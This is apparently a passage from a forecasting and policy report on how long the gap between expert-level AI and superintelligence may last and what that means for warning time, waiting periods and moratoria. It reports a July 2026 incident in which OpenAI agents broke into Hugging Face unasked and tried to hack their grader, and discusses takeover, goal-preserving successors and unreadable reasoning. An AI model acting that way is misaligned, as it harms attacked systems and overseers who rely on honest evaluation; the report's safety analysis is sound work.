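Alexander's main argument for a short gap between expert and genius level is that in many fields AI went from below a child's ability to an expert's in a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. The argument depends on AI progressing about as fast beyond expert level as it did before, which people who expect a catch-up slowdown deny. Alexander himself lists scarce training data above human level among his reasons for a longer gap.

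His odds for the more demanding endpoint also reflect the time new technology takes to spread, a delay separate from training. Inventors usually need many people to tinker with the current technology before they can see how to make the next. If each advance takes more than a year to spread, a hundred successive advances can't fit into one year, however intelligent the inventors are.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

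In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. In the story, AI that can do any coding job at an AI company arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows in December, nine months later.

The forecast behind the story was slightly slower. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. Their median forecast for superintelligence was April 2028, about a year later. People who quote the one-year figure usually leave out the 80% range, which ran from June 2027 to after 2100, or from three months to more than 70 years after the superhuman coder.

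To get these numbers, they estimated how long each step would take human researchers without AI's help, then how much AI would speed up the work. For example, they thought people would need 19 years to get from AI that matches the best AI researcher to AI that is vastly better. They expected AI to make this research 25 times as fast at the start of the step and 250 times as fast at the end. The 19 years of work would take nine months at the starting speed and less than one month at the final speed. If the speed-up rises steadily, the step takes between three and four months.

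Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed no growth in the computing power used for training, so the one-year forecast depends almost entirely on AI speeding up AI research. The 19-year estimate was also little more than a guess, with an 80% range from 2.3 to 380 years.

### The AI Futures Project's later model

In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with a simulation, which it describes in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The simulation follows AI through five milestones:

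- **Automated coder:** an AI company could replace its whole coding staff with AI.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI matches the top human at AI research and makes all human AI researchers obsolete.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** AI is further above the company's top researcher than that person is above the median researcher, by a factor of two.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
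- **Superintelligence:** AI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Top-expert-dominating AI is what this report calls expert-level AGI, so the gap after expert level is the time between the last two milestones. The group's headline odds are for a period that starts much earlier, at the automated coder.

The simulation first predicts when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It slows the trend if the supply of chips or researchers grows more slowly, and speeds it up as AI starts to help with the research.

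What happens next depends on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and five of them turn out to be useful. If AI automates the coding, nobody waits for programs any more, but the chips can still run only 100 experiments. If AI with better taste picks the experiments and ten are useful, progress doubles on the same chips. So in the later stages of the simulation, coding matters less and less and taste matters more.

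Progress then accelerates if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. The group measures this balance, which resembles r, by how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes relative to the previous one. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves. If the first doubling took four months, six doublings would take about 12 months at a ratio of 0.7 and about 40 months at 1.2.

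The real difference is smaller, because the new model also counts growth in chip supply, which *AI 2027* left out. The ratio is also very uncertain. Taste alone makes doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it speeds them up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The group based that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range on various measures. If there is a catch-up slowdown, AI moves through the human range faster than it will move beyond it, so even this less aggressive model would predict progress that is too fast near the end. The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guesses that modelling data properly would delay the milestones a bit.

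Lifland published the odds that the model gives with his settings, and his own odds after allowing for what it leaves out.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The model's median is therefore more than three years, while Lifland's is between one and three. His is shorter mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These take longer to speed up than software, but he thinks they could still bring superintelligence within three years when better taste alone would not. He also expects companies with abundant AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments.

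An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything can also do all the coding, so it can't arrive before the automated coder. Lifland's figures therefore imply at least a 60% chance that the gap between expert-level AI and superintelligence is shorter than three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author, made similar adjustments but warned that he trusts the model less on how fast takeoff goes than on when it begins.

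### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

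The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues convert its estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because many of the fastest futures had reached 1.7 by growing more steeply than that allowed. As a check, they extended several simpler trends, including how much of its research Anthropic has automated and how much faster its staff say they work. These trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

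These forecasts are mostly about when the gap will begin, but they also bear on how long the step before it will take, from mastering AI research to mastering everything else. No superhuman AI researcher existed when the update came out, so if AI matches the top experts in every field before 2028, that step will have taken less than 14 months. Each forecaster gives this at least a 35% chance.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes that step. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR studied AI research inside an AI company, while people who expect slow progress mostly doubt that an AI which excels at AI research will soon match experts in fields where it lacks data. Someone who held that view before METR's report therefore has no reason to drop it now. The inference seems valid to me, and it applies more strongly to the gap between AGI and superintelligence, which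 METR's report addresses even less.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's staff as productive as they report. In his figures, making every researcher s times as fast is equivalent to having about s² times as many researchers. A sevenfold speed-up would then be equivalent to having 49 times as many, so Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

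Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, takes a position between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he estimates the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that when progress is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can greatly change the date of a milestone.

### How much time data limits would add

Tom Davidson estimates in his piece for Forethought that data limits would probably no more than double the length of a software intelligence explosion. The estimate doesn't give a total length, but it implies that an explosion that would otherwise last a year would probably last two at most. It applies only if there is an explosion, and it leaves out delays from other causes, such as a shortage of chips.

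The sceptics in Transformer think the discoveries that AI still needs will take much longer, "maybe five years, maybe 20, maybe longer." Some of those discoveries are needed to reach AGI at all, so this is not a forecast of the gap, though people often read it as one. The optimists in the same article describe an interval of less than a year between AI automating its own improvement and AI being able to transform the world. Tom Reed would add several years to that. He also doubts that automated researchers would be much good at finding new paradigms, which Davidson is relying on them to do.

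Toby Ord's range of six months to 20 years is for the time a new superintelligence would need to gain senior-level experience, so it is not a forecast of the gap either.

The longest gap worked out in detail comes from a forum post, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). In its scenario, AI becomes able to build its own successors between 2028 and 2032, but learns new skills only when a company trains the next model. Each round of learning takes weeks or months, however fast the AI thinks. Meanwhile, the supply of chips grows more slowly because chipmakers run short of machines and skilled workers.

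Progress would then have to wait for robots. AI takes two to three years to make them widely useful, and industry takes three to five more to build them in large numbers. If robots that build robots double industrial capacity every year after that, ten years give a thousandfold increase (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and with it enough chips to make learning a thousand times as fast:

(2 to 3) + (3 to 5) + 10 = 15 to 18 years

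The post offers this as an upper limit for a world in which nobody finds a better way for AI to learn, and its author puts the chance of a takeoff by 2032 at 50%. Commenters objected that chipmakers would expand sooner and that investors would pay for robots before they were profitable, either of which would shorten the gap.

### Erdil, Kokotajlo and Patel

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself fast enough to make something like ten years of progress in six months, with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He expects limitations such as inefficient learning to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has taken over the research.

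Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but that doesn't mean he expects a long gap. Without an intelligence explosion, AGI and superintelligence could both arrive late but close together. His figures are evidence about whether the fastest route to superintelligence will work, but they don't show how long the slower routes would take.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, had changed his mind over the previous few months. Transformer had quoted him as a sceptic who suspected that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he forecast it by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

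Patel expects AI to master AI research soon, and many years of progress to follow within a single year. AI's results in mathematics persuaded him. It solved famous problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, but showed little sign that it could ask deep questions of its own. That is a serious limitation for mathematicians, who want to understand their subject. Patel argues that it matters much less in AI research, because companies care whether a method works and don't need to know why.

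The argument is weaker where an experiment takes far longer than checking a proof, as many training runs do. Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The gap discussed here starts at that level, so his forecast could be exactly right whether the gap is short or long.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano warns of a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. This is also a forecast of a date, and it gives no starting point for measuring the gap.

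### The intervals side by side

The table includes only intervals that a forecaster states or that follow from the forecaster's own figures.

| Forecast | Date | From | To | Interval | What drives the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | Median about 1 year | AI speeds up AI research, with no growth in training compute |
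| AI Futures Project (Lifland's view) | December 2025 | Automated coder | AI far above the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | Research taste, the supply of chips and wider automation |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that matches top experts at virtually everything | At least 35% under 14 months | METR's speed-up continues and carries over to other fields |
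| Astral Codex Ten | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | Median 4 years | AI keeps up its pace through the human range |
| Astral Codex Ten | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI that advances technology a century in a year | Median 10 years | How fast new technology spreads |
| Optimists in Transformer | 2026 | AI automates its own improvement | AI able to transform the world | Under 1 year | Automated research finds an efficient learning algorithm |
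| Davidson in Forethought | September 2026 | Start of a software intelligence explosion | End of the explosion | Data limits at most double it | Lost human data slows every step equally |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Undated | Slow-learning AI that builds its successors | AI that sets off a software intelligence explosion | At most 15 to 18 years | Slow learning and a shortage of chips |

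No two rows measure quite the same thing. Only Alexander's forecasts start at something close to AGI and end at something clearly beyond human ability. His medians are longer than those of forecasters who start at automated coding or research, although their earlier starting points alone would make their intervals longer. The difference must come from the forecasters' beliefs, above all about how much automated research will achieve.

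### How far to trust the forecasts

*AI 2027* predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its measurable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. At the 65% pace, a takeoff that takes one year in the story would take about 18 months.

Forecasters who predict test scores well can also still be wrong about how much useful work AI will do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about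 how much benchmarks reveal about real ability.

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates by years. Its December 2025 model moved full automation of coding three to five years later, a change the group attributes more to better modelling than to new evidence. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods, partly because nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder. Three months later, METR reported results that the improved model had not predicted either. Frequent revision is a sign of honesty, but dates that move by years within months need wide margins of error, and the group has even less confidence in its forecasts of takeoff speed.

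These comparisons don't test forecasts of the gap, because no gap has ended. They cover a period in which AI was mostly catching up with people and could learn from what people had written. If progress slows beyond expert level, even forecasters who correctly predicted how fast AI would catch up could turn out to have expected superintelligence too soon.

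## What the length of the gap means for safety planning and warning time

A two-year gap between AGI and superintelligence would give governments less than two years to act. Warning time is the time between recognising a sign of danger and the last moment when a response would still work. People would first have to notice that AGI had arrived, and they would have to start any response early enough to finish it before superintelligence appeared.

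### Calculating the warning time

Suppose it takes six months to recognise AGI, nine to agree on a response and six to carry it out. With a 24-month gap, the response has to start by month 18. Recognition comes in month 6, which leaves 12 months of warning. Reaching agreement takes nine of them, so three months are left over:

24 − 6 − 9 − 6 = 3

With a 6-month gap, the same steps give:

6 − 6 − 9 − 6 = −15

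People would recognise AGI just as superintelligence arrived. To finish in time, they would have had to begin 15 months before AGI.

Preparation can shorten these steps. For example, evaluators could already be working inside the AI companies, a law could already specify the response, and the companies could have rehearsed it.

| Months needed to… | 24-month gap | 6-month gap | 6-month gap with preparation |
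|---|---|---|---|
| recognise AGI | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| agree on a response | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| carry it out | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Months left over** | 3 | −15 | 2 |

These numbers are invented, but the delays have real causes. AGI has no obvious arrival date, because AI reaches human level at different times in different fields. Outsiders may also be unaware of the most capable systems. Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that many AI rules apply only to models that companies release. A company could let a model think for far longer in-house than any customer could afford, and the model could pass human level without anyone outside knowing. Testing also takes time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) notes that more capable models have problems that short tests tend to miss, such as problems that appear only in swarms or during long tasks.

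Reaching agreement may take the longest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

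### How a long gap could help

Some people who worry about AI would welcome a slowdown. Transformer reports that when AI fell behind the most ambitious predictions, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, said "Thank God we have more time".

Researchers could use the gap to study AI of roughly human ability before anyone built something stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

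Researchers might also get a preview of stronger systems. Developers can improve AI by training a bigger model or by letting an existing one think for longer. Ord told 80,000 Hours that longer thinking costs money every time someone uses the model. He estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in pretraining with longer thinking makes each task cost about ten times as much. Replacing two 100-fold increases would therefore make each task 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as expensive, so an AI that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000.

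Hardly anyone could routinely use an AI that cost $10,000 an hour, but a government could afford to study it. The price would reach $10 an hour in three years if it fell tenfold a year, or in about five years if it fell fourfold. Ord suggests paying for a demonstration at the United Nations. Even at $1 million an hour, delegates could question a superhuman AI for six hours for $6 million. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that such an expensive AI would struggle to take over anything, because there wouldn't be enough chips to run many copies.

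The preview has limits. Models tend to become incoherent when they think for ten times as long, unless developers train them not to. Prices could also stop falling while the AI was still too expensive for most work. And people can learn little from an expensive version of today's technology about a future system that works differently.

Human-level AI could also help with safety research. If it made this research three times as fast, a 24-month gap would allow six years of work at the old pace, and a 6-month gap only 18 months. But Ord worries that AI will speed up capabilities research more than work on alignment or governance. People would then be less prepared for each new level of ability than if AI had not helped with research at all. He also warns that a misaligned AI could preserve its goals in the successor it designed, and so compromise all later models.

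How much safety research gets done during the gap depends on the gap's cause as well as its length. If progress is slow because nobody can reliably judge work above human level, alignment research may be slow for the same reason, since much of it consists of judging whether an AI's behaviour is as good as it looks. In that case, a gap twice as long would allow less than twice as much safety research.

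Another benefit of slower progress is that AI could cause smaller failures before it could cause a catastrophe. Ord points out that people learned to manage cars and guns by living with weaker versions that did limited harm. If AI made five years of progress in one, the failures that would otherwise lead to regulation might never happen.

One such failure came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei says he now wants AI development to slow down because of this incident and because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer. The incident shows that warnings can come before AGI, so warning time can begin before the gap does. But a warning doesn't guarantee a quick response. Four months after the incident, Amodei's proposal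 for legislation was still what he called an "early outline".

### Why a long gap might not help

AI may become dangerous well before it becomes superintelligent. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within a similar period and wants a pause, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose the gap lasts 24 months, but large numbers of human-level AIs could do irreversible damage from month 12. The response then has to be finished by month 12:

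12 − 6 − 9 − 6 = −9

Three months to spare have become a shortage of nine, although superintelligence arrives no sooner.

Competition can also reduce the time available for safety planning. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a nine-month lead can stop for nine months before its rival catches up, whether the gap between AGI and superintelligence lasts two years or twenty. A long gap may even shrink the lead, because a rival can train on the leader's outputs for far less than the leader spent developing the same abilities.

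Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI takes over research, extra chips can do the work of extra researchers, so America could catch up quickly if it had to. Parrack also considers how this could fail, for example if China pooled its chips and American companies didn't, or if export controls broke down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. That helps America against China, but it doesn't protect an American company that slows down alone.

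A long gap might also make people complacent. Transformer observes that people tend to worry less if they think they have a couple of decades to solve the problem. But companies would keep buying chips during the gap, and if one company then found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, it could use all those chips at once. Most of the progress might come in the last few months of a ten-year gap, with little warning in the first nine years that it was close.

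### Whether safety evidence would carry over

Studying human-level AI helps only if the results also apply to superintelligence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that they would. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he argues that language models will always be bad at some of the things an AI would need to transform the world. In June 2026 he added that he regretted the word "plateau". He noted that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the last, but chess programs will never take over the world. Language models might also keep improving at some things without ever managing others.

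Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to succeed, one that relies much more on reinforcement learning, as he thinks the brain does. Much of the safety discussion in 2023 was about language models as imitators and the characters they play. Byrnes doubts that that discussion would stay relevant for every other kind of AI. Some systems might raise older worries about agents that pursue goals. Such an agent could have reason to gain power and avoid being switched off, whatever its goal, or it could learn a goal its developers didn't intend.

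If Byrnes is right, researchers could spend a ten-year gap making language models safe and still know little about the superintelligent system that ended it. A slowdown in language models would not be reassuring either, since Byrnes says he would be slightly less worried if scaling them up were enough to transform the world.

His argument is somewhat weaker now than in 2023, because developers use far more reinforcement learning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal, and their behaviour was closer to the older worries than anything a chatbot did in 2023. Lessons from them might carry over better to the new kind of AI, but nobody can tell how well until it exists.

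Safety methods that depend on reading a model's reasoning are especially vulnerable. Ord considers it extraordinary luck that today's models reason in human language, which lets researchers follow much of their thinking. If Davidson is right that AI may need a richer medium than words to master complicated new ideas, the advance that ended the slowdown could also make AI's reasoning unreadable. Ord wants a ban on unreadable reasoning now, and hopes researchers will come to see developing it as deeply wrong. He thinks companies already seem reluctant to give up readable reasoning, but they would have to stay reluctant even when unreadable reasoning worked better.

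Other precautions depend much less on how AI works. Security against model theft, outside evaluators with access to a company's staff, and records of how the company uses its chips would be useful for almost any system. They are a safer choice for anyone who expects AI to change during the gap.

### How much time current measures would buy

Companies and governments can also try to slow AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, roughly employee-level access for evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to reach powerful AI first.

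Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also acted on its own, pausing model launches and bringing in outside evaluators. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making AI more capable. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

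He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company might lose much of its lead in six weeks, but Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the training run can start later with better methods. Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Another pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a real sacrifice.

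A waiting period does more, because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei suggests the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In the table, the delays before superintelligence are theirs and the other delays are Lifland's. All these estimates assume the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

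| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that matches top experts | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Most of the delay comes before AI matches the top experts. A 14-day wait postpones that point by about 28 days and superintelligence by about 37, so it lengthens the gap by only about nine days. A 60-day wait lengthens it by about three weeks if the lower figure of 3.5 months applies. These estimates are rough because each is the difference between medians from two separate studies. But they suggest that waiting periods would give people more time to prepare for AGI and very little extra time to study it.

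Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the year or two he hopes for. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Even if each generation were delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days. He compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

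Stronger measures could add more time. Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% limit on computing for capabilities research would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up a more lasting system. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how such a system might work, with the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios for *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

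The main disagreement is about how much safety work remains. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for future ones. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, even with AI's help. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks doing this work will probably require an international agreement. If he is right, a natural gap of two or three years would also be too short.

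### Planning for a short, a long or an unknown gap

If the gap will last only months, anything that requires people to agree has to be ready before AGI. If it will last years, some of the work can wait, and would probably turn out better if it did, because researchers could test their ideas on real human-level AI.

| | Gap of months | Gap of years |
|---|---|---|
| Ready before AGI | Protection against theft, outside evaluators, verified records of chip use, legal power to stop training, agreements on sharing power | Protection against theft, outside evaluators, verified records of chip use |
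| Can wait until after AGI | Technical work that AI can do quickly and people can check | Detailed safety standards, large studies of human-level AI, parts of an international agreement |
| Main danger | AI acts before institutions can | Rivals catch up, attention fades or a new kind of AI makes the evidence obsolete |

Records of chip use belong in both columns because other rules depend on them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to improving AI, to safety research and to customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Without such checks, a company could break almost any restriction by using chips that nobody monitors. During a 14-day waiting period, for example, it could secretly use the new model for research in another data centre.

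Some agreements are possible only in advance, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a deal to share power after AGI. Countries have a reason to sign while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the winner would have much less reason afterwards. The paper also warns against leaving every problem to superintelligent advisers, because some problems will arrive before there is AI that people can trust to solve them.

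Few of these preparations are finished. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI down eventually. He warns that they will use bad methods if nobody has worked out good ones by then.

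Since nobody knows how long the gap will be, it makes sense to start with the measures needed whether it is short or long. Beyond those, overestimating the gap is a worse mistake than underestimating it. If governments prepare for a gap of months and it lasts ten years, they will have spent money early and written some rules that need revision, but if they prepare for ten years and it lasts six months, it will be too late to do the work they put off.

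Once AI matches human experts, planners could track how long each further improvement takes at constant spending, since extra chips can hide a slowdown. Shrinking intervals would suggest a gap of months, and growing ones a gap of years. Planners should also track progress in AI research separately from progress in slower fields such as medicine. If AI research sped up while medicine lagged, superintelligence in every field could still be years away, but people might lose control of AI development much sooner. And if AI learned to learn as efficiently as people do, planners should switch to the short-gap plan at once, even after years of slow progress.

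### Ord's case for a portfolio

In July 2026, Ord argued that people who work on AI risk should, as a group, cover the full range of possible timescales, though individuals can specialise. His median date for transformative AI, which he describes as AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science, was 2038, but his 80% range ran from about three years to more than a century. He wants some people to prepare for AI that arrives next year and others to build treaties, institutions and research fields that take a decade.

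His main argument is about expected value. Suppose a five-year project has a 50% chance of coming too late, but would do ten times as much good as a quick project if it finished in time:

0.5 × 10 = 5

The long project is worth five times as much on average, even though it achieves nothing half the time. Ord thinks people avoid such projects partly because they would feel foolish if AI arrived first, but feeling foolish wouldn't make the choice a bad one.

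Ord accepts that near-term work is more concrete and that fewer people do it. A stronger objection is that long projects depend on short ones. If AI arrives early and nobody has prepared, there may be no later period in which a new institution could help. Ord also gave his dates before METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's mathematical results, which led several forecasters to expect AI much sooner. If the long project in the example has a 90% chance of coming too late, instead of 50%, it is worth no more than the quick one. There is still a case for a portfolio, but more of the effort should go to projects that produce results within a year or two.

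### Ord's case for a moratorium

Ord also wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers this to a pause because a pause suggests that development will restart automatically, whereas a moratorium would last until society decided there was a compelling case for ending it. He has not settled where to draw the line, which could be a maximum level of ability, a limit on how much AI may improve each year, or a limit on the computing power that companies use for automated AI research.

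He argues that developers have no right to impose such risks on everyone else. Even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He also thinks building superintelligence would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

The United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement by destroying equal numbers of chips or allowing inspections. The superpowers did something similar during the Cold War, when they sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. The usual objection is that neither country could ever check on the other, but Ord replies that many of the people who say this have thought about the problem for less than a day.

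Ord expects leaders to become more willing to agree as the danger becomes easier to see. That depends heavily on how long the gap lasts. Leaders can see for themselves what AI does if it spends years slightly above human level, but if it passes through that range in six months, they may have to decide before they have seen much.

A moratorium could also make things worse. Ord acknowledges that companies might wait just below the line with a growing supply of chips, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended. To limit that supply, he suggests restrictions on the few companies that make chipmaking machines. He adds that a long moratorium might become normal and discourage investors from betting on its end. Leicht also objects that a pause could leave the world in a worse position when progress resumed. Byrnes warns that a limit on larger training runs might push researchers towards better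 algorithms, which he considers the more dangerous kind of progress. His objection applies less to limits on automated research.

The length of the gap also affects how safe a moratorium would be. If a moratorium stopped development at AGI and superintelligence were only six months of work away, a company that cheated could get there before inspectors caught it. If superintelligence were ten years of work away, inspectors would have far more time to notice.
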